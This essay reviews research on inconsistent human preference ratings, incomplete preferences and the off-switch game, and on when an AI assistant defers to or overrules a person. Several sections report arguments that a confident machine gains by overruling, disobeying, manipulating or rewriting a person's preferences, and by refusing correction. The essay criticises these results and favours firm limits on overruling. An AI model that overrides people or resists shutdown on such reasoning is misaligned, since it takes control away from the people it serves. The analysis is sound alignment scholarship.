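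Some of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any preference. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time.

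Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 conflicts of this kind. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. They chose these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts describe what inconsistency looks like but don't measure how common it is.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about frequency. In its dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in the dataset that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Most ratings were fairly stable, with the two versions scored within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but the scores were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. Three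 pairs are too few to give a general rate, and a reader could dispute whether the wordings are equivalent.

One study reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency and simulated many panels of five, counting a request as harmful if most of a panel scored it above 50. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't cancel out as random error would.

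The one-in-five figure needs caution because it may be the sum of two separate results. The paper's appendix reports that verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Together that is 28, or just under 19%.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. Nobody rated the same request twice in this dataset, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's scores. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that range from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater might give a low score to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and a high score to a request for methods. This measure would class her as inconsistent, even though her scores reflected real differences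 between the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether removing such raters would produce a better reward function.

Some of the disagreement between raters was systematic, too. Li, Mire and colleagues found that features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in scores, and raters' traits explained a further 2% to 7%, depending on the model. For instance, people who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher scores. This is evidence of real differences between people, but it can't show that any one of them would give the same score next month.

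An obvious way to check whether a rater's preferences are settled is to ask the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repetition exposes unsettled preferences better than it confirms settled ones, because a rater who gives the same score twice may just remember the first. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking at least 20 other questions in between, and preferably repeating the question in a different session. Even then, two raters could each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

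Some inconsistent answers are still useful. If someone chooses one reply over another in three-quarters of the contexts where a developer asks, Ghafouri and colleagues would treat that as a weak preference and let a model learn from it. They object to treating it the same way as a random score for a greeting or a choice that depends only on which reply came first.

### A rational agent in a faulty shell

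In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much of behavioural economics misdescribes people whose choices depend on context. It treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become behaviour. Economists then try to remove the distortion and recover what the inner agent wants. The equation π = *d*(*R*) has the same structure, with the reward function *R* as the inner agent's preferences and the planner *d* as the shell.

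A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and fruit when the fruit is. An economist who believes in the inner agent will say that at least one of these choices is a mistake. But even if she knew everything about both desserts, paid full attention and had perfect self-control, she might still feel more like eating whichever she saw first. She would then have no false beliefs or reasoning errors to correct, so correcting errors would not give her a consistent ranking of the desserts. Infante and colleagues argue that economists have assumed that correct reasoning would produce consistent preferences, without describing any reasoning that would.

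One reply is that correcting a mistake doesn't require a complete inner agent. Norma picked the wrong box because she had forgotten what was in it. She wanted one fruit more than another, which is enough to call her choice a mistake, even if she has no ranking of every possible meal. This reply justifies many everyday corrections, but it doesn't cover the cafeteria customer.

A defender could also say that the inner agent is only a simplification, like a frictionless surface in physics. That is reasonable for the drivers whose routes Google studied, since most of them presumably want a shorter trip, but it works less well when the inferred preference comes from the simplification itself. A physicist can measure the friction she has left out, but when a person has no settled ranking of cake and fruit, nobody can measure the error in an inferred one.

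The best reply is that people have some of the inner agent's preferences and lack others. Ariely's students couldn't put a stable price on a keyboard, but almost all of them preferred it to the trackball. A machine can serve the preferences people do have as long as it represents the missing ones as missing, which an ordinary utility function can't do.

### Where a utility function fails

Take the customer who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. A utility function that agreed with all three preferences would need

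$$U(\text{onions}) > U(\text{pineapple}) > U(\text{mushrooms}) > U(\text{onions}),$$

which would make a number larger than itself. Every utility function therefore contradicts at least one of her preferences. There are six ways to rank the toppings without ties. Three of them contradict one preference, and the other three contradict two.

A machine that fits a utility function to her answers may not detect that her preferences are circular. Suppose it asks about each pair equally often, and she follows her circle 90% of the time. The three toppings are placed symmetrically in the circle, so the Boltzmann model fits best when it gives them all the same utility. The machine would then conclude that she doesn't care about toppings and predict that she will choose at random, although anyone who knew about the circle could predict nine answers out of ten. If somebody showed her the circle, she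 might agree to rank the toppings consistently, but she would be forming a ranking she didn't have before.

Missing preferences cause a different failure. The woman who can't rank a job near her ageing parents against a better one abroad might be indifferent between them. Adding a $1,000 bonus to the job abroad would test this. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now choose the job abroad, as she would if the two jobs were otherwise identical. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent.

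No utility function can describe her preferences. If a function gives the two original jobs equal values, it must rank the job abroad higher once the bonus is added. If it gives them unequal values, it ranks one above the other from the start. Either way, it contains a ranking she doesn't have, and a machine that maximises it will act on that ranking.

### Using several utility functions at once

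An alternative is to describe her with a set of utility functions and to exclude an option only if another option is better according to all of them. If *A* is the set of options and *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the utility functions, the acceptable options are

$$C(A) = \{x \in A : \text{no } y \in A \text{ has } u_i(y) > u_i(x) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Suppose she has two utility functions, one for her career and one for her family, and a third job comes up in a distant city:

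| Job | Career | Family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near her parents | 4 | 9 | Acceptable |
| Abroad | 9 | 3 | Acceptable |
| In the distant city | 3 | 2 | Excluded |

The job in the distant city is worse than either of the others on both counts, so her assistant can take it off the list. The rule doesn't rank the remaining two. Even if a $1,000 bonus raised the career value of the job abroad from 9 to 9.1, the rule still wouldn't rank them, which matches how she sees them.

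A single score would rank the jobs, but someone would first have to choose how much each consideration counts. If her career gets 54% of the weight, the job near her parents wins by 6.30 to 6.24, but at 55% the job abroad wins by 6.30 to 6.25. Her preferences don't determine which weight is right, and the scores also depend on the units used for each scale. The rule for excluding options avoids both problems because it never compares a unit of career with a unit of family.

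*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also considers a stricter rule, which keeps an option only if it is the best according to at least one utility function. This rule can exclude a good compromise. If the distant job were replaced with one worth 7 for career and 7 for family, the first rule would keep the new job, because neither of the other jobs beats it on both counts. The stricter rule would exclude it because it is the best on neither, even though it has the highest score when career and family count equally.

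Ariely's wine buyer fits the same framework. We can model her with one utility function for each price, from $5 to $30, that might be the most she would pay for the ordinary bottle. Under all of them, she should buy that bottle at $4, refuse it at $31, and prefer the rare bottle. The functions give different answers at $25, so a random number can influence her choice. An assistant could act for her where all the functions give the same answer. If it asked her whether to pay $25, her answer might depend on how it asked.

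If a set contains enough utility functions, almost every option is favoured by at least one of them, and the rule excludes almost nothing. A set of utility functions also can't represent circular preferences. If onions beat pineapple on every function, and pineapple beats mushrooms on every function, then onions must beat mushrooms on every function too. The set can at most treat the pizza customer's three toppings as incomparable, which leaves out the pattern in her choices.

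### How forced choices make a consistent person look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues consider somebody with two utility functions who must choose between two options that she can't compare. They suppose that she chooses by weighing the two considerations, but that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. Her career might get 48% of the weight on Monday and 56% on Tuesday, after a good meeting.

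Let Δ<sub>1</sub> be how much better option *x* is than option *y* on the first utility function, and Δ<sub>2</sub> how much better it is on the second. The first consideration gets an average weight of *t*, and *s* measures how steady the weight is. The probability that she chooses *x* is then approximately

$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s},$$

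where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal bell curve.

Suppose the woman choosing a job gives her career and family equal weight on average, with *s* = 20. The job abroad is 5 better for her career and 6 worse for her family than the one near her parents. The formula gives a probability of about 34% that she chooses the job abroad, so if a developer asked her many times, she would choose it about one time in three. But she would never choose the distant city over the job near her parents, because the distant city is worse at any weight.

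If a person has two utility functions, a machine that assumes she has only one will treat her less frequent answers as mistakes. The formula for her choices is almost the same as a standard model of an error-prone chooser. The main difference is that her apparent errors become more common when an option is better in one way and worse in another. She is following both utility functions faithfully, and the apparent errors arise because the question allowed only two answers.

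This can affect how much say she has. In a version of the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine never does best by deferring to a person if it is certain of her utility function and believes that her choices contain errors. A consistent person could therefore lose control of a decision because a form had no box for "I can't compare these". If she can give that answer, and the machine keeps her utility functions separate, then letting her decide is always at least as good as acting without her by at least one of them. But if she also makes errors, a machine that is certain of her utilities will still do better, by its own calculation, if it acts alone.

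The proof assumes a particular way of resolving hard choices, and the paper doesn't test real people. But like Ghafouri and colleagues, it suggests letting raters say that they are unsure or can't judge, which is easy to do. Adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the results dramatically.

Such a button would still mix up several states of mind. Some raters would press it because the options are incomparable, some because they don't care, and some because the options are too close to tell apart. The last group has a preference, and a clearer description might help them see the difference, but it wouldn't help the woman with two job offers, who already sees exactly how they differ.

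## When should a rational assistant overrule a person?

A machine that mistakes a person's hard choice for an error has a reason to overrule her. But sometimes she is making an error, and the machine's choice may be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to determine when a machine whose only objective is a person's good would still let her overrule it.

### Act, stop or ask

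An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It can book the room at once, which is worth *U* to her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the booking and wait for Alice to either approve it or switch the assistant off. As in other assistance games, the assistant's only aim is to maximise Alice's utility, and she knows *U* but the assistant doesn't.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that she approves a booking worth *U*. The advantage of deferring to her, compared with the best the assistant can do alone, is

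$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

If Alice is rational, she approves the booking when *U* is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise. Deferring to her is then never worse than acting or stopping:

1. Because she approves good bookings and rejects bad ones, deferring yields max(*U*, 0), whatever *U* turns out to be.
2. That amount is never less than *U*, which is what acting yields, and never less than 0, which is what stopping yields.
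3. Its average is therefore at least E[*U*] and at least 0, so Δ ≥ 0.

If the assistant thinks that *U* could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which every value of *U* from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. This assumes that asking has no downside. If being asked annoyed Alice enough to outweigh the 8-unit gain, the assistant should book without asking.

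The proof also relies on Alice's decision depending on *U*. Lightning could switch the assistant off too, but it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the assistant would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. The theorem gives a machine with other aims no reason to accept correction.

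### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the assistant is certain that the booking is worth 10. Acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10π, which is less unless Alice is sure to approve. If the assistant is certain that the booking is worth −10, stopping yields 0 and deferring yields −10π, which is worse unless she is sure to reject. So an assistant that is certain of a person's utility defers only if that person is perfectly rational, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

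Most cases fall in between. Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability *q*. Acting without her is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times q \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times (1-q) \times 10 \;=\; 10q - 2.$$

Suppose a machine is 80% confident that an act is good, and that a good act would gain 10 and a bad one would lose 10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6. Deferring to a person who judges correctly with probability *q* has an expected value of 10*q* − 2, so the machine does better by deferring only if *q* is above 0.8. It would overrule someone who is right 75% of the time, because deferring to her is worth 5.5. The threshold equals the machine's own confidence because the possible gain and loss are the same size. If a bad act would lose 30 instead of 10, acting would be worth 2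 and deferring 14*q* − 6, so the machine would defer to anyone who is right more than about 57% of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula that works for any beliefs the machine might have. It also lets the person be better at judging good acts than bad ones, or the reverse, and this makes a surprising difference. In the case with gains and losses of 10, where acting alone is worth 6:

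| Good acts she approves | Bad acts she rejects | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 95% | 5.5 |
| 95% | 70% | 7.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 6.0 |

The machine would overrule the cautious supervisor in the second row, who catches nearly every bad proposal, and defer to the lenient one in the third. It expects most of its proposals to be good, so it loses more from a supervisor who blocks good ones than from one who lets bad ones through. It is indifferent between overruling and deferring to a supervisor who approves everything.

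These calculations use the machine's own estimate of how likely the act is to be good. Suppose the true chance is 50%, but the machine believes it is 80% and overrules someone who is right 75% of the time. The machine calculates that overruling gains half a unit, but acting is actually worth 0 and deferring would have been worth 2.5. An off switch is most useful when the machine is wrongly confident, which is also when the machine has the least reason to keep it.

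Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to defer, but would also make it less useful. A machine with no information about what a person wants can't pick a sensible act to propose. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the machine had more acts to choose from.

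### Noisy people and a toddler in a car

They also analyse a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, and so approves an act with probability π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β*U*</sup>). If the machine's belief about *U* is a normal bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the act gets better, and *C* is the event that she reverses what the machine would have done alone. The second term is what the machine would lose if her reversals were unrelated to how good the act is. The first is what it gains because they are related, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty.

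Suppose β = 1 and the machine expects the act to be worth 2. If the standard deviation of its belief is 1, it loses about 0.2 by deferring. If the standard deviation is 4, it gains about 0.7 by deferring to the same person, because it is less certain of the act's value and has more to learn from her.

At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this is because the toddler's reasoning is limited, and that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

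The example is convincing, but the formula compares only how often the person is right with how confident the machine is. It does not include reasoning capacity. An experienced driver who is right 75% of the time would lose her off switch if the car were confident enough, just as the toddler does.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

The machine in the off-switch game makes one decision, but the robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) receives a long series of orders and can learn from them. Each possible action has several features, such as price and distance, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of these. Only the person knows the weights. At each step she orders an action, sometimes the wrong one, and the robot either carries it out or does something else.

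Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys a person with one that estimates her preference weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate. They prove that the best possible robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational, and whenever she isn't, the obedient robot does worse for her on average.

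A robot can help a person by overruling her because it remembers her earlier orders. A single order may be a mistake, but after many orders the robot knows how much she values different things well enough to notice an order that doesn't fit. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually help her more by overruling her, but it takes longer to learn what she values because her orders are less reliable evidence.

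These proofs assume the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose an assistant models Mara as caring only about price and distance. She can choose a cheap café nearby, an expensive one far away, or one exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. Whatever weights she gives them, one of the other two cafés scores at least as high as the middle one. If she asks for the middle one because her brother works there, the assistant will keep treating her request as a mistake.

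In simulations with 10 possible actions, a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards models with too many features.

They also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether some set of weights can explain each one. If it often can't find such weights, it assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Robots with this safeguard did better than those without it when features were missing from the model, and no worse when none were.

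The safeguard detects missing features, but not a bias that the robot has mistaken for a preference. Mara's errors don't average out over time, as the simulated people's Boltzmann errors do. An assistant that heard her orders only at the doughnut shop could explain them all as a preference for doughnuts. It would become confident in that explanation and might then overrule her when she asks for salad at noon. Milli and colleagues accept that people aren't noisily rational. They recommend that robots lean towards obedience until their models of people are better, and eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

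### From disobeying to taking control

Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more disturbing conclusion from the same reasoning. In an appendix, they consider a machine that can change a person's behaviour by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercion. It can either leave her alone or override her, making her perfectly maximise a reward function it has chosen from then on.

Suppose Mara really values salad at 10 and doughnuts at 6. If the machine leaves her alone, she buys the doughnuts and gets 6. If it overrides her and maximises her own reward function, she gets the salad and 10. A machine meant to do the best for an irrational person can therefore always do better by overriding her, even if it only helps her get what she already wants. Milli and colleagues had argued that the best robot would sometimes disobey her. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a robot "would take control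 away from an irrational human".

A machine might have reason to change even a rational person's desires. Suppose Mara reliably gets her salad, which is worth 10 to her, but the machine assigns a 1% chance to the idea that whatever it makes her want is what she really wants. It could give her a new desire so easy to satisfy that the result would be worth 100 if that idea is right, and 9.5 by her old standard if it is wrong. The expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than the 10 she gets now.

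Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, measured by her own reward function. The definition distinguishes an advertisement that informs her from one that manipulates her. But it has no neutral starting point, so a machine that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They say the main problem is that their mathematics doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

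The argument assumes that the machine knows Mara's real reward function, but a theorem by the same researchers shows that it couldn't have learned this from her behaviour alone. The argument also assumes that being overridden can harm her only through its effect on what she gets. Most people would reject that assumption, and a machine that respected their objection would need a way to account for it.

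### Small errors and private knowledge

Neth argues that a machine might not defer to a person even if it is uncertain about her preferences. One reason is that deferring is valuable as a way of learning, and a machine may not always expect to benefit from learning. In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, as long as it is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions. Designers might want a machine to give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such a machine may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation to be practical, and a machine that knows it might update wrongly can sometimes have good reason to refuse information.

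Neth's other objection is that the machine may misread the answer. Suppose the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, so booking at once is worth 40. If the assistant can rely on her answer, asking is worth 40.5. Now let ε be the probability that her answer doesn't match her real preference, because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

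$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon) \times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, the assistant would be happy to hear what Alice thinks, but it would book the room whatever she said.

A misheard answer affects the machine's decision in the same way as a mistaken one, so this extends the result about error-prone people. Neth adds that a very small error rate can be enough to stop the machine from asking. If 1.2% is enough, designers have to give the machine the right initial beliefs about people's preferences, which is presumably as hard as specifying what people want. The off-switch game had seemed to spare them that task, because a machine that got people's preferences wrong would accept correction. Neth's more serious example is a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn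 the sky orange.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine that knows something a person doesn't may do best by not always deferring to her, even when she is perfectly rational. In their example, Alice's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has found a program to delete some files, and only the assistant knows which system the program suits. Running a program that suits the computer has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. A new program crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and an old program fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

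Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, Alice does best by approving only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average payoff rises to 1.75. If the assistant can tell her everything it knows, always deferring becomes optimal again. Giving her only some extra information doesn't always help, and Garber and colleagues construct cases where it leads the assistant to defer less.

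### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices, without her consent, for her own good. The usual example of an easy case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, Mill would let him.

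Soft paternalism, which fits Mill's view, permits interfering with a person's choice only when it isn't informed and voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop Mara from walking to a noodle shop that closed last month, but would let her buy the doughnuts, since she knows what they are. A hard paternalist might make her stick to the salad. Soft paternalism largely agrees with Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to disregard choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

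The calculation in the off-switch game is a form of hard paternalism, because it depends on whether the person is likely to be right rather than on whether she understands the choice. The two tests lead to different decisions when someone knowingly does something unwise. An assistant would deny the toddler an off switch under either test, so that example doesn't help to decide between them.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler approach called nudging. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people tend to choose better, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. The standard example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) attributes the appeal of nudges to the prospect of making people better off without coercion and at little cost.

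Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to make people better off by their own judgement. That works for someone who wants a pension and never gets round to the paperwork, but Mara's judgement at noon conflicts with her judgement at three. Nudging also weakens the case for asking her at all. An assistant that proposes salad and waits for her answer is formally deferring to her, but if it has worded the proposal so that she will almost certainly agree, it learns very little from her answer about what she wants. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* proposes that AI systems ask questions that help people think, instead of steering them towards a choice made in advance.

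### Is autonomy part of utility or a limit on it?

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term good, and says technical work alone can't answer this. The answer depends partly on how an AI should take account of her autonomy.

One option is to add autonomy to the person's utility function. In the case where acting is worth 6 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 2, suppose that acting without asking lowers her utility by 2 because she minds being overruled. Acting is then worth 4, so the machine defers if she is right at least 60% of the time, instead of 80%. This explains why it can be reasonable to grab a friend's arm at a kerb without asking, but not to choose her career for her.

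The protection shrinks as the stakes rise. If the act could gain or lose 100 instead of 10, and the harm to her of being overruled is still 2, she has to be right 78% of the time. People tend to care most about making their own decisions when those decisions are important, so the harm of being overruled should probably rise with the stakes. But the machine then has to estimate how fast it rises, as well as how reliable she is and how much is at stake, and a mistake about any of these could lead it to overrule her wrongly.

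The alternative is to treat autonomy as a limit on what the machine may do to increase her utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a mathematical counterpart. The machine's objective has separate terms for deferring to the person, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deference has so much more weight than the task that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the one-step version of the game, the machine therefore always waits for her answer, however unreliable she is.

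Deferring can leave the person worse off than if the machine had acted. If she is right only 60% of the time, deferring is worth 4 when acting would have been worth 6. If she is right 10% of the time, deferring is worth −1, and she would be better off without the machine. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept correction without doing good on balance, or the reverse. This design guarantees that the machine does no harm on average, provided that the person switches it off whenever she has reason to expect harm and that switching it off is itself safe.

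*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a similar ranking, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the task. Both designs use a kind of utility function, so a limit on maximising can be written into the function the machine maximises. The disagreement is about whether any benefit to the person could be large enough to justify overruling her.

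For a capable adult's decisions about her own life, a limit on overruling her seems the better choice. A machine that weighs her autonomy against other benefits will sometimes overrule her because its estimates are wrong, and it has no independent way to identify those cases. The toddler example shows that the limit can't protect everyone, but the exception can depend on whether a person can understand the decision, not on how often she is right. Doctors already follow a similar rule, under which a competent adult may refuse a life-saving operation even if her doctor is certain that she is making a mistake.

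Under this rule, the assistant orders Mara's doughnuts when she asks for them at three. But if she told it at noon to refuse, it has to disobey one of her two instructions, and she understood the decision when she gave each one.

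## Which preferences count when they change?

Mara's instruction at noon conflicts with her order at three, and the next morning she may disagree with the order again. She might feel sluggish, wish she had eaten the salad, and be annoyed that the assistant gave in.

What Mara wants therefore depends on when someone asks her, and the assistant can influence which preference she ends up with. If it shows her a photograph of the salad just before she reaches the shop, she may keep to her plan. If it tells her the next morning that a few doughnuts do no harm, she may stop regretting them. She could end the week equally satisfied either way, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant served her well.

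### Present, lasting and future selves

The simplest answer is that only the person's present preferences count. Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) defends a related view about rationality, that what a person should do depends only on her beliefs and desires at the time, so her earlier plans don't matter in themselves. An assistant built on this view would order the doughnuts at three.

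A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this answer uncomfortable. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he begs her to revoke it. If only his present self counts, her promise to the young man gives her no reason to refuse.

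Favoring the preference a person has held longest is a sensible way to discount a passing mood, but duration alone seems to be the wrong measure. Under this rule, Mara's taste for doughnuts at three might count for less than the wish to eat well that she has had for years. But suppose a woman wanted for thirty years to retire to the coast, and last year she came to hate the sea. Moving her there would satisfy the longer-lasting preference and make her miserable. The rule would also reward a machine for changing someone's preferences early and then keeping them that way.

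Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and has her choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities. Suppose three of Mara's selves rate the meals on a common scale:

| Self | Salad | Doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| At noon | 8 | 5 |
| At the shop | 4 | 9 |
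| The next morning | 9 | 3 |

With equal weights, salad wins by 7 to about 5.7. If the self at the shop gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, doughnuts win by 7 to 5.8. So someone still has to justify the weights. They also have to justify the common scale, since a 9 at the shop may not mean the same as a 9 the next morning.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes choices where even this information is missing. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully know what it will be like for her until she has one, and having one may change what she cares about. She might prefer her freedom now and later be unable to imagine preferring it. Paul suggests that such a choice can depend on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. An assistant with good data about other parents could predict whether she will be glad she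 had a child. But if the experience itself makes her glad, the prediction doesn't give her a reason to rank her later values above the ones she has now.

### When the machine can change what it serves

In most of these cases, life changes the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a machine that can do it. They start from the standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, which has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, and the machine's action *a* can change θ as well as the state *s*:

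$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

If one policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the machine can simply follow it. Otherwise the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts. They compare eight ways to decide:

| Definition of alignment | Which judgement scores each moment | Main weakness |
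|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she holds at that moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The one she holds at the end | Gives her earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The one she holds at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have held without the machine | Rules out using better judgements that the machine helps her reach |
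| Constrained real-time reward | The one she holds at that moment, but the machine must leave her preferences to develop as they would without it | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The one she holds now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which is correct |
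| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to hold; each must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An example with a personal trainer app shows how the first and last of these fail. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. The app can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or lets her become tired again. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. While energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over five steps, the totals are:

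| What the app does | Each step judged as she feels at the time | Every step judged by tired Diana | Every step judged by energetic Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never nudges | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Always nudges | 300 | −500 | 500 |

Under real-time reward, the app should nudge Diana. The first nudge loses 100, but it changes her so that she rates each of the next four at 100. With these numbers, changing her is worthwhile whenever the app plans at least three steps ahead, so the app can override her objection by removing it. ParetoUD forbids even one nudge, because tired Diana would rate it 110 lower than being left alone. ParetoUD would also rule out any other help that she would object to in her most reluctant state.

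Many people would approve of nudging Diana. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second story, in which a recommendation system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first and is delighted afterwards. A general rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who wants the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs more information.

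One objection is that the model can't directly express people's preferences about their own preferences. Diana may wish, even on the sofa, that she were the kind of person who exercises, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and say that adding such preferences might help, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant for a system that interacts with people in thousands of different situations.

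Using a single reward function that treats Diana's mood as part of the situation doesn't solve the problem either. The designer must still decide whether tired Diana's opinion counts when energetic Diana gets the nudge. The most natural version scores each moment by her mood at the time, which is the same as real-time reward.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that if Diana's ratings are accurate, the app makes her better off. This argument assumes that a rating of 100 means the same thing whichever state she is in, an assumption Pettigrew's weighted average also requires. It also assumes that she rates honestly. If tired Diana knew how the app used her answers, she could rate a nudge at −1,000 to prevent it, and energetic Diana could raise her own rating in response.

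### Why a fixed target doesn't remove the incentive

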